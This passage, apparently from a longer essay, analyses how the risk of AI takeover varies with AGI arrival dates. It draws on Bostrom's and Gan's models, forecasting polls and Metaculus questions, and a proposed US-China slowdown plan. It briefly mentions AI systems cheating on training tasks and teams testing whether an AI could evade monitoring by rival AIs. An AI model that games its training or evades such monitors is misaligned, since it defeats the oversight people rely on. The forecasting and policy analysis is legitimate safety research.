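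The best date depends heavily on people's aims, even if they agree about the danger. With 10% yearly progress, someone who follows Bostrom and counts the life-years of existing people would wait 9.4 years. Someone who wanted only to minimise existential risk, and who accepted McAleese's figure of 0.003% a year for other dangers, would wait about 71 years. Someone who wanted only to avoid takeover would have no reason to stop waiting, because P(t) never stops falling.

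Bostrom's argument for a short wait is therefore compatible with a high risk of takeover. His P(t) measures deaths from AI, and some people might survive a takeover, so he thinks the highest acceptable chance of takeover could be higher still.

### A burst of progress after arrival

Bostrom also considers a two-stage model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI is ready to deploy and researchers can work with the real system. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year. After that, progress returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, then becomes very slow.

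Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years after AGI is ready, and in some cases also to reach that point sooner. Reaching it sooner brings forward both the rapid safety progress and the medical benefits, and Bostrom's calculation counts the lives saved by not waiting. The result doesn't mean that earlier arrival lowers the risk of takeover.

Pausing before deployment can reduce takeover risk more than a later arrival date does. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 50%, falls by 5% of its current level each year before AI arrives, and halves during the first year after arrival. If AI arrives in three years and is deployed a year later, the risk is about 21%. If it arrives in 12 years and is deployed immediately, the risk is 27%. Arrival in 12 years followed by a one-year pause reduces the risk to about 14%.

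The weakest assumption in both versions is that waiting reliably improves safety. Even the two-stage model sets the pace of safety progress in advance. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could move development to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. The risk might then stay the same or rise over time.

### Safety research during takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models the period after transformative AI arrives. In the model, progress from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed. Catastrophe is defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is close to takeover.

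The company in the model divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45% serves customers, 50% goes to research that makes AI more capable, and 5% goes to safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI also speeds up capability research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

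State hazard is the monthly danger from having a model of a given capability, and step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. Each increase of 0.693 in S halves both hazards. H is the total hazard over the whole rise in capability, and the probability of catastrophe is again 1 − e^(−H).

The important unknown is how fast safety research adds to S. Gan points out that nobody has measured this in terms of hazard. He instead infers it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it.

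To get from those judgments to a number, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start. Safety research continues at its usual level during the pause, while computing power stands still. His best fit is that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 36% of the original hazard remains:

1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493

Waiting adds another 0.018, because the automated coder itself is slightly dangerous. The total is 0.511, which gives the required 40%.

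This calculation makes the two judgments consistent, but it provides no evidence that either is right. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% for the safety-case regime, the same method would have implied that safety research is much less productive. Gan says that his numbers show what the project's judgments imply and are not estimates.

### Learning first

Gan uses the model to test two promises a regulator might make. The first is a ceiling on the combined hazard from three leading companies, which he sets at 0.049 a month. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake.

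The company might keep both promises by putting all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then following its original development path one year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so capability research will need only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research, which leaves nothing for customers until development ends in month 30.

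This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at its "productivity bound", the lowest productivity of safety research at which both of its promises still hold. That bound is 69% of the fitted value. At the fitted value itself, the risk is 2%. The 2% is the fairer figure to compare with the 75% risk at full speed, because both assume the same productivity. If research were less productive, the full-speed risk would be above 75%.

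If productivity is below 57% of its fitted value, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who can't rule out productivity at half the fitted value therefore can't guarantee both. The paper doesn't establish whether a plan can meet both when productivity is between 57% and 69% of the fitted value.

This problem would remain with a lower starting risk, which many people would find more realistic than 75%. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the 57% and 69% thresholds stayed the same. He lowered the ceiling in proportion each time, so the company still needed to cut its hazard by the same factor. Meeting the original ceiling would have been easier.

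The plan also assumes that lessons from early models will still protect people from much stronger ones. This is probably the weakest assumption after the productivity figure, because some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in more capable systems. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models become more capable, the plan needs productivity about 7% higher than the fitted value.

### When slowing down adds danger

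Gan's model also shows when a short pause stops paying. If the company afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, a month's pause changes the cumulative hazard by

hazard saved = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, when nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe. With the usual amount of safety research, the saving turns negative just before month 16 of the 18-month climb. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

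Slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Under that assumption, one rule in the paper raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which lengthens the climb in capability from 18 months to 30. The company therefore spends longer at every dangerous level, while the step hazard stays the same.

A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points in this case, because the company would have more computing power when it resumed and would pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Starting the pause in month 15 would raise the risk by 7.7 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on fast progress being no more dangerous per step than slow progress. If it is more dangerous, a burst of growth after the pause could increase the risk, as the compute overhang argument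 suggests.

Bostrom's case for waiting until the real system exists seems to conflict with the case for pausing early, but Gan's model can produce either result. In his basic scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it starts immediately. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the climb and half of earlier knowledge stops being useful, the best start moves to month 9.2. Even then, waiting helps only modestly, lowering the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

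### What the models imply about arrival dates

McAleese's conditional risk curve is a straight line that falls by one point a year. Bostrom's basic model gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Both apply to the date when superintelligence arrives or goes into use.

Gan's model describes how the speed of AI progress after the automated coder arrives affects risk. It starts from that arrival, whether in 2027 or 2037, and the 75% already includes the effect of any preparation before then. The model therefore can't show whether a later arrival date would be safer.

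Its treatment of safety knowledge can still help us think about arrival dates. If research before arrival also reduces later hazard by a constant proportion each year, the curve falls more slowly than Bostrom's when the risk is high. The table compares the three curves, each starting at a 75% risk if transformative AI arrives now. The last two columns assume 10% yearly progress as an illustration, not an estimate.

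| Delay before arrival | Risk falls by one point a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Hazard falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 years | 70% | 44% | 56% |
| 10 years | 65% | 26% | 38% |
| 20 years | 55% | 9% | 16% |

Even when forecasters agree on the starting risk, the shape of the curve makes a large difference, with estimates after ten years running from 26% to 65%. The two 10% columns also differ by 12 points, so "10% safer each year" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether the probability or the hazard falls by 10%.

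Gan's fitted rate of 8.3% a month describes research during a pause when the automated coder already exists, and even there it rests on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Applying it to the years before arrival would be a mistake, because earlier research may be much less productive. With that rate, one extra year would reduce a 75% risk to about 39%.

The distinction between state and step hazard still applies. In Gan's scenario, the automated coder's starting hazard is only 0.00235 a month, or about 2.8% over a year with no safety progress. Earlier AI is presumably even less dangerous. A later arrival should therefore add little takeover risk from existing AI, although the other dangers McAleese describes would continue to accumulate.

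In this scenario, a pause could reduce the risk before a cutoff year by more than it reduces the total risk. Suppose an automated coder arrives at the start of 2039. At full speed, the climb ends in mid-2040, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the 12-month pause that Gan uses to represent the safety-case regime, the climb ends in mid-2041 and the total risk is 40%. A month-by-month calculation from his equations puts only about 7 percentage points of that risk before the end of 2040. The pause therefore reduces the risk by the end of 2040 by 68 points and the total risk by 35, because most of the remaining risk falls in the first half of 2041.

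## What forecasters answer when asked by arrival date

McAleese's and Bostrom's curves follow from assumptions about how quickly safety improves. Forecasters can also estimate directly how likely a catastrophe would be if AI arrived in each of several periods, but few have done so. The two main sources are a 2022 online poll and a Metaculus question that followed it, both about existential catastrophe from AI rather than takeover.

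### Lifland's 2022 poll

In September 2022 Eli Lifland posted a poll, *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where AI risk is often discussed. He said he knew of no earlier survey about how the risk varied with timelines. *Forecasting thread* asked people to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in a given period. It set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the answers are estimates of q, the chance that it ever happens. Lifland did not define AGI, and a reader who asked for a definition got no reply in the thread.

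Lifland's own answers fell slowly, from 65% for arrival before 2025 to 60% for 2025–30, 55% for 2030–40, 50% for 2040–60 and 45% after 2060. He called them exploratory. He had started from an overall risk of about 50% and divided the other 50%, where things go well, into three routes:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense precautions are enough (10%).
- Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI (20%).
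- Researchers do the same hard work, but governments and companies also slow development down, which gives them a long time with systems that are useful to study and not yet too dangerous (20%).

He thought the date made little difference to the first, easy route and mattered most for the second, where extra years would help the safety field grow. He was unsure about the third, because later arrival would probably bring more warnings, but the companies leading by then might care less about alignment and be harder to bring to an agreement. If the easy route stays at 10% whatever the date, his answers imply that the two harder routes together succeed 30% of the time if transformative AI arrives in 2025–30 and 45% if it arrives after 2060.

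Most poll respondents drew steeper curves than he did. The table lists Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, and two people identified by username.

| Forecaster | 2025–30 | 2030–40 | 2040–60 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 72% | 65% | 45% | 31–34% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
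| Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| sbowman | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| matthew.vandermerwe | 36% | No answer | No answer | 63% |

The medians leave out double votes. Kokotajlo voted once on each site, not realising that both linked to the same poll. Two other accounts with almost the same name probably belong to one person. For arrival after 2060, one account answered 21% and the other 40%, so the median is 31% or 34%, depending on which answer is counted. Without the double votes, each of the four questions has 39 to 41 answers.

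The 35 people who answered all four questions gave medians of 74%, 60%, 45% and 34%, so the decline isn't just the result of different people answering each question.

Individual answers show the same pattern. Of the 37 people who gave figures for both 2025–30 and after 2060, 35 gave the later period a lower risk. The median drop was 38 percentage points, compared with 15 for Lifland. Only sbowman and matthew.vandermerwe gave the later period a higher risk, each by 27 points, and neither explained why in the thread. They may have thought that current AI is unusually easy to align, or that later competition would be worse, but that is a guess.

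Grace's curve looks almost flat beside Kokotajlo's because her risks are much lower, but the two forecasters roughly agree on the proportional effect of the arrival date on cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − q). Between the first and last columns, Grace's hazard falls from 0.128 to 0.041 and Kokotajlo's from 2.30 to 0.69, a cut of about 70% in each case. Lifland's falls by only 35%.

The poll is better evidence about the direction of the curve than about its height. Its respondents chose to take part, came from sites where people worry about AI more than most, and had no incentive to be accurate. Their names appeared beside their answers, so some may have followed others. Many also probably knew the argument that extra time allows more safety work, which may partly explain why they nearly agreed on the direction.

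### A question that closes in 2125

The poll soon led to a version on Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?*, which opened on 8 October 2022. In November 2025 the site's forecasts of that risk were 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28% for 2030–39, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99.

The Metaculus risks are lower than the poll's medians in every period, and they fall proportionally more as the arrival date gets later. The last Metaculus figure is less than a third of the first, while the poll's median after 2060 is a little under half its figure for 2025–30. Most of the Metaculus fall comes early, with a 22-point drop between the late 2020s and the 2030s and only one point between the last two periods.

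Each figure is an average over a period, so the drop can't all happen at the start of 2030. AI that arrived in December 2029 would be about as dangerous as AI that arrived a month later. A forecast of risk by 2040 that uses the curve should probably smooth it, with risks above 28% for the early 2030s and below 28% for the late 2030s.

The question closes on 1 January 2125, a century after forecasts made in 2025, so forecasters have little reason to be careful. The outcome can also test at most one of their figures. If AGI arrives in 2032, nobody will learn what would have happened had it arrived in 2050, so a forecaster loses nothing by never updating the later figures.

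Questions about extinction also give forecasters a reason to understate the risk. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. If humanity survives, the answer is "no", and a forecast of 0% would have scored best. If humanity doesn't survive, there are no scores. A forecaster who cared only about their record would therefore always enter 0%. Existential catastrophes that leave people alive avoid this problem in principle, but forecasting sites may no longer be operating after a takeover.

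On LessWrong, scrooge mcduck makes the same complaint about Manifold, a site where people bet with play money called mana. People who bet on doom can't collect if they are right, and people who bet against it must tie up their mana for years when it could earn more elsewhere. The prices therefore behave like opinion polls, and a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* described such markets as polls weighted by mana. Metaculus users make forecasts instead of buying shares, but a question that closes in 2125 has much the same weakness.

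A partial solution is to reward people for something organisers can check sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about its AI results with the institute, explains that the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored higher if they predicted the others well.

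People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Some evidence suggests they are better at short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they are also better at forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom they may have known well. Reciprocal scoring can make people think harder about a distant question, but a group that shares a mistake can still score well.

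### Extinction within five years of AGI

*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), another Metaculus question, has a much closer deadline and a far lower forecast. It closes in January 2036. In November 2025, its 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance of extinction. By 26 October 2026, it had 168 forecasters and the figure was 1%.

Forecasts on the same site put existential risk at 28% or 50% and extinction at 1% or 2%. Much of the gap comes from the wording, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive, and extinction can take longer than five years. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years if AI takes over gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. If every existential catastrophe were a takeover, a 28% risk would imply a 7% chance of extinction, and about one in seven of those extinctions would have to happen within five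 years to produce the 1% figure.

That isn't absurd, and the forecasts on another of the site's questions fit it fairly well. On that question, 71 forecasters estimated when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe made humanity extinct before 2300. Their median date was February 2046, with a middle range from 2033 to 2086. They therefore put half the probability of such an extinction after early 2046, even though they presumably expected AGI well before then.

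The forecasters also seem to expect a fairly mild world five years after AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts for that point were a population of 8.79 billion and economic growth of 7.4% a year, well below the 19% or so that Christiano's slow takeoff requires. Only 41 and 35 people had answered those two questions. The median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence was 28 months, but the upper end of the range was 117 months, nearly ten years. If the five years are counted from a weak form of AGI, in many cases superintelligence won't yet exist when they end.

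The incentive problem is strong here because forecasters can only collect a score if the answer is "no". The 1% is therefore probably somewhat too low, though it is hard to say by how much. It is also a poor guide to the risk of takeover, because most people might survive one.

### Putting the answers into the formula

Lifland published his arrival probabilities together with his curve. The table combines those probabilities with his curve and, separately, with the Metaculus curve. The last periods differ slightly, since the Metaculus one ends in 2099 and Lifland's has no end date.

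| Arrival | Probability (Lifland, 2022) | Lifland's q | Contribution | Metaculus q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2025–30 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% | 50% | 4.00% |
| 2030–40 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% | 28% | 7.84% |
| 2040–60 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% | 16% | 4.00% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% | 15% | 5.70% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% | | 22.04% |

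Lifland's total of 50.45% is close to his starting guess of about 50%. AGI arriving before 2040 contributes 20.9 percentage points of the total. With the Metaculus curve, the same arrival dates contribute 12.3 points.

Multiplying the chance of arrival before 2040 by the average takeover risk gives a lower figure than the full calculation, because early arrival is more dangerous. Lifland puts that chance at 37%, so this shortcut gives 18.7% with Lifland's risk curve (37% × 50.45%) and 8.2% with the Metaculus curve (37% × 22.04%). It understates the near-term risk by about a tenth on Lifland's curve and about a third on the Metaculus curve, which falls much more steeply relative to its height. With the poll's medians, the shortcut gives about 18% and the full calculation 24.8%, so the shortcut is too low by a little over a quarter.

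None of these figures is adjusted for the lag between arrival and catastrophe, which matters a good deal because arrivals in the 2030s account for 15.4 of Lifland's 20.9 percentage points. If a third of the catastrophes from those arrivals happened after 2040, his figure would drop to 15.7%, and counting only takeovers would lower it a little further.

Lifland's arrival dates are also very old for this subject. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. Weights of 45% for arrival before 2030, 35% for the 2030s and 10% for each later period would roughly match this forecast. With those weights, the Metaculus curve gives a 32.3% chance of existential catastrophe from AGI that arrives before 2040, up from 12.3%, even though the estimated risk for any given arrival date is unchanged. The shortcut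 gives 28.3%.

This update is rough because it pairs a curve from November 2025 with arrival dates from October 2026, and because forecasters may have had different systems in mind when they answered the two questions. But it shows why an old figure for the risk "by 2040" goes out of date faster than the curve it is based on.

### What superforecasters said about AGI by 2070

After the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which didn't ask about AI risk by arrival period, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, supposing that AGI had arisen by 2070. Their definition of AGI was essentially the same as Samotsvety's. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's unconditional forecasts of extinction from AI.

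| Median forecast of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' risk estimate rises from 0.225% to 1% when they assume AGI by 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, which leaves about 0.095 percentage points of the unconditional estimate for the case where AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. Dividing that by the 87% probability of that case implies a risk of about 0.11%, a ninth of the risk with AGI by 2070.

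The apparent steepness of this curve comes mostly from comparing having AGI with not having it. The 87% includes worlds where AGI never arrives and worlds where it arrives in 2095, with only five years left to cause extinction. The 1% averages over every arrival date up to 2070. A forecaster who thought AGI equally dangerous in 2030 and 2060 could have given the same answers.

The table is more informative about the lag. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk triples when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, so they place two-thirds of the risk at least 30 years after AGI. The experts' estimate rises only from 6% to 7%. People who expect lags as long as the superforecasters do would see very little extinction risk before 2040, even if AGI arrived in 2027. But some of the later risk may be unrelated to AI, because the follow-up question asked for the chance of human extinction without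 naming a cause.

A later study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), measured more directly how much superforecasters would learn from AI's progress. It asked eight of them how their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 would change if they knew the answers to other questions. It scored each question by the average size of the change its answer would produce, as a percentage of the maximum possible for any question.

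A question about AI matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. A question about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people failing to respond effectively scored highest, at 6.34%. This group would therefore learn far more from evidence of real harm than from the arrival of human-level AI. But the score also depends on how likely the forecasters think each answer is, so a low score doesn't prove that arrival would leave their view unchanged. They may have felt fairly sure what the answer would be. The result is only suggestive because it comes from eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk.

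### Why differences between people are a poor guide

Ordinary surveys can show whether people who expect AGI sooner also report higher risks, though this comparison may not reveal the curve. The February 2026 survey of 59 Summit attendees found a weak link of this kind. The correlation between the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI and their estimate of the risk by 2100 was −0.25, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

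A correlation of −0.25 means that differences in AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. The estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, so someone whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically give a risk about six points higher. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero if the 59 respondents are treated as a random sample.

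The survey's respondents weren't a random sample, and several people objected to it on those grounds. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of views, given them essays promoting some of those views, and then presented their agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic named several camps that such an event might miss, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought that about half of those camps were decently represented.

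The essays probably had little effect on the correlation, since they mainly concerned which risks deserve more resources, but the choice of people could affect it a lot. As a third commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. The middle half of the Summit's AGI dates ran from 2031 to 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation, a harder milestone, ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. A narrow range of dates can explain little of the difference in risk.

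Selection may also have weakened the correlation, which could be more negative than −0.25 in the wider population. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might work on AI safety even if they think the danger is moderate, whereas someone who expects it in 2060 will probably do so only if they think the danger is very high. A summit of such people would include few who combine late dates with low risks, which would push the correlation towards zero or even make it positive.

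Even a perfect sample wouldn't reveal how any one forecaster thinks the risk depends on the arrival date. Three forecasters might expect AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2040 and put the risk at 40%, 30% and 20%. The correlation would be −1, yet each of them might believe that the date makes no difference. If all three instead put the risk at 30%, their dates and risks would show no relationship, but each might still believe that the risk falls by two percentage points for every year of delay. They would then disagree about the risk at any given date. The forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 would put the risk from AGI arriving in 2040 at 10%, while the one who expects it in 2040 would put it at 30%.

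Kokotajlo described a real case of this in the LessWrong copy of elifland's thread. He had often said that humanity would probably be fine if the researcher Ajeya Cotra was right to expect AGI much later than he did. With her timelines, his overall risk would have been below 50%. Yet he put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived in 2040–60, which surprised him. His explanation was that AGI could arrive in 2042 for stranger reasons than Cotra being right. In his example, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful 15-year ban, which ends when North Korea builds AGI. He thought such worlds were more dangerous than the one Cotra expected because AI would by then be cheaper to make, there would be more spare computing power and takeoff would be faster.

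His estimate for late arrival therefore combined cases where progress was simply slow with cases where fast progress was interrupted, and he said he was very unsure of it. He was fairly confident only that the risk would be very high if AGI came soon. Someone who inferred his estimate for late arrival from the opinions of people with later timelines would have guessed too low.

Forecasters also differ from each other much more than their own answers vary by arrival date. In Lifland's poll, answers for arrival in 2025–30 ranged from 3% to 99%, while the median respondent's own estimate was 38 points lower for arrival after 2060 than for 2025–30. The eleven members of Samotsvety Forecasting gave answers from 4% to 98%, assuming AGI by 2070.

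In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cause of such differences. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. Over that time, the median probability given to existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

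The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group gave a median of 2045, and the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

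The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. This set of outcomes is broader than existential catastrophe alone. The sceptics expected most of the danger to come centuries later than the concerned group did, so they placed almost none of it before 2040.

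## How delay and new information change the estimate

The concerned group and the sceptics came fairly close to agreeing about the next thousand years, but not about the years before 2040. Similarly, one forecaster's estimate for 2040 can change while their long-run estimate barely does. The probability of takeover by 2040 may fall because AI has become safer, or only because the dangerous period now comes later. The 2040 figure alone doesn't show which, regardless of whether it fell because of a deliberate slowdown, uneventful years or new evidence about arrival dates.

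### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the plan, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

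In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the countries set up inspections. It then resumes under a shared capability limit, which the countries raise together. By the mid-2030s AI matches top human experts, and the countries hold it at that level. AI systems from rival companies monitor each AI at work, and teams keep testing whether an AI could evade the monitoring. Once people have AIs that do honest research, they put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the countries could keep holding AI at that level.

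The part of the formula that Plan A changes depends on the milestone. If the milestone is superintelligence, Plan A delays arrival by ten years. If it is top-expert-dominating AI, as in the four-period example, Plan A delays arrival by perhaps a few years and then greatly lengthens the lag.

The project estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Even if it does happen, he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. According to Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, he has changed his mind at least once about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so the 5–20% range is provisional.

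Kokotajlo has put the risk on the present course at about 70%. If both of his figures describe the same outcome, and the world follows either Plan A or the present course, his overall risk is about 67% with a 5% chance of Plan A (0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 70%) and 59% with a 20% chance. Plan A would reduce the risk by 55 percentage points, but it lowers the forecast by only 3 to 11 points because it probably won't happen.

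### Risk removed and risk postponed

The risk by 2040 is the risk ever minus the risk after 2040, so when a delay changes these figures,

fall in risk by 2040 = fall in risk ever + rise in risk after 2040

The risk that the delay removes is the fall in the probability that AI ever takes over, and the risk that it only postpones is the rise in the probability of a takeover after 2040.

Neither of Kokotajlo's figures has an end date, so the split by date in this table is invented. It counts the catastrophes in his estimates as takeovers and assumes that 65 of the 70 percentage points of risk on the present course fall by 2040. It also includes a 3% risk by 2040 under the delay, because the deal could fail early.

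| | Present course | Delay that makes AI safer | Delay that achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2040 | 65% | 3% | 3% |
| Risk after 2040 | 5% | 12% | 67% |
| Risk ever | 70% | 15% | 70% |

Each delay cuts 62 points from the risk of AI takeover by 2040. The delay in the middle column eliminates 55 of those points and moves the other seven past 2040. The delay in the last column moves all 62 past 2040, so the total risk is unchanged.

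Anyone who expects a serious slowdown, or is judging a proposal for one, should report the risk of a takeover at any time as well as the risk by 2040. Otherwise, a ban that expired in 2041 would look almost completely successful even if it only postponed the risk.

At the end of Plan A, in 2040, people deliberately give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. This isn't a takeover if the AIs are as trustworthy as people believe, but if people have misjudged them, it could count as a takeover by 2040.

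### An extra year or two

Slowdowns can also be much shorter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing AI development to gain an extra year or two.

In the four-period example, with an average lag of four years, delaying every arrival by two years lowers the risk by 2040 from 13.9% to 12.2% if the AI is just as dangerous. The risk over all time stays at 21.5%, so the delay only postpones 1.7 points of risk. If people used the delay to cut the danger by 10% a year, both figures would fall by about four points, to 9.9% by 2040 and 17.4% over all time. A short delay pushes little risk past 2040 unless AI was going to arrive shortly before then, so the 2040 figure is less misleading for a two-year delay than for a ten-year one.

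Kokotajlo doubts that a year would be enough to solve alignment. He expects developers will need to pause several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. AI that reasons in readable text, for example, might need several times as much computing power as AI that reasons in a form people can't read, but it would be easier to monitor. Companies also train AI on some tasks it can complete only by cheating, and with more time they could find and remove those tasks. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research.

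### How a slowdown could fail

A ten-year deal might collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Kokotajlo's 15% estimate implies that the deal is unlikely to collapse. If a collapse restored the 70% risk of the present course, the deal could collapse in at most 21% of cases (15 ÷ 70), even if nothing else went wrong. Over ten years, that is about a 2.4% chance each year. If the chance were 5% each year, the deal would be 40% likely to collapse within ten years, which alone would create a 28% risk.

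He replies that a collapse would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because researchers would have learned more about alignment. The risk after a collapse might therefore be below 70%. His 15% still looks optimistic to anyone who expects such agreements to be fragile.

A collapse of the deal could be worse than no deal if chips had accumulated in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks companies might resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power. Under Plan A, the rival powers would destroy the chips built since the deal. They could do this through remote switches, or by each building new data centres where the other could easily reach them. In his example, the US builds in Mongolia and China in Canada.

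Tom Davidson, another critic, suggests restricting the supply of chips instead, while letting software improve. If the deal collapsed, companies would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, since governments might not destroy such valuable equipment when the time came. But he argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new methods are more likely to break alignment techniques than larger versions of old ones are. Extra chips would also make it easier to run a safe design that needed ten times as much computing power. Davidson's version seems better if the deal is likely to collapse suddenly, and Kokotajlo's if it is likely to last.

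Another objection is that rivals could cheat or catch up. China or the US might hide the missing 1.5% of chips and train a dangerous AI in secret. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The inspected projects could also adjust their speed to stay ahead, though the secret project would probably steal some of their progress.

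Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no one has a monopoly on powerful AI. Rivals catching up is a bigger problem for a country that slows down alone. Lifland and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, though they suspect the true gap is larger. An American slowdown of a year or two could erase a lead of that size. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one also slows the other. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because China would take the request more seriously.

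Controlling chips might not be enough if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably publish a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the spread of such ideas. Another pointed out that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits, but worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. If the first reader is right, Plan A could fail well before 2040 even if neither country broke the deal.

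Governments could also waste the extra time. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them started with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

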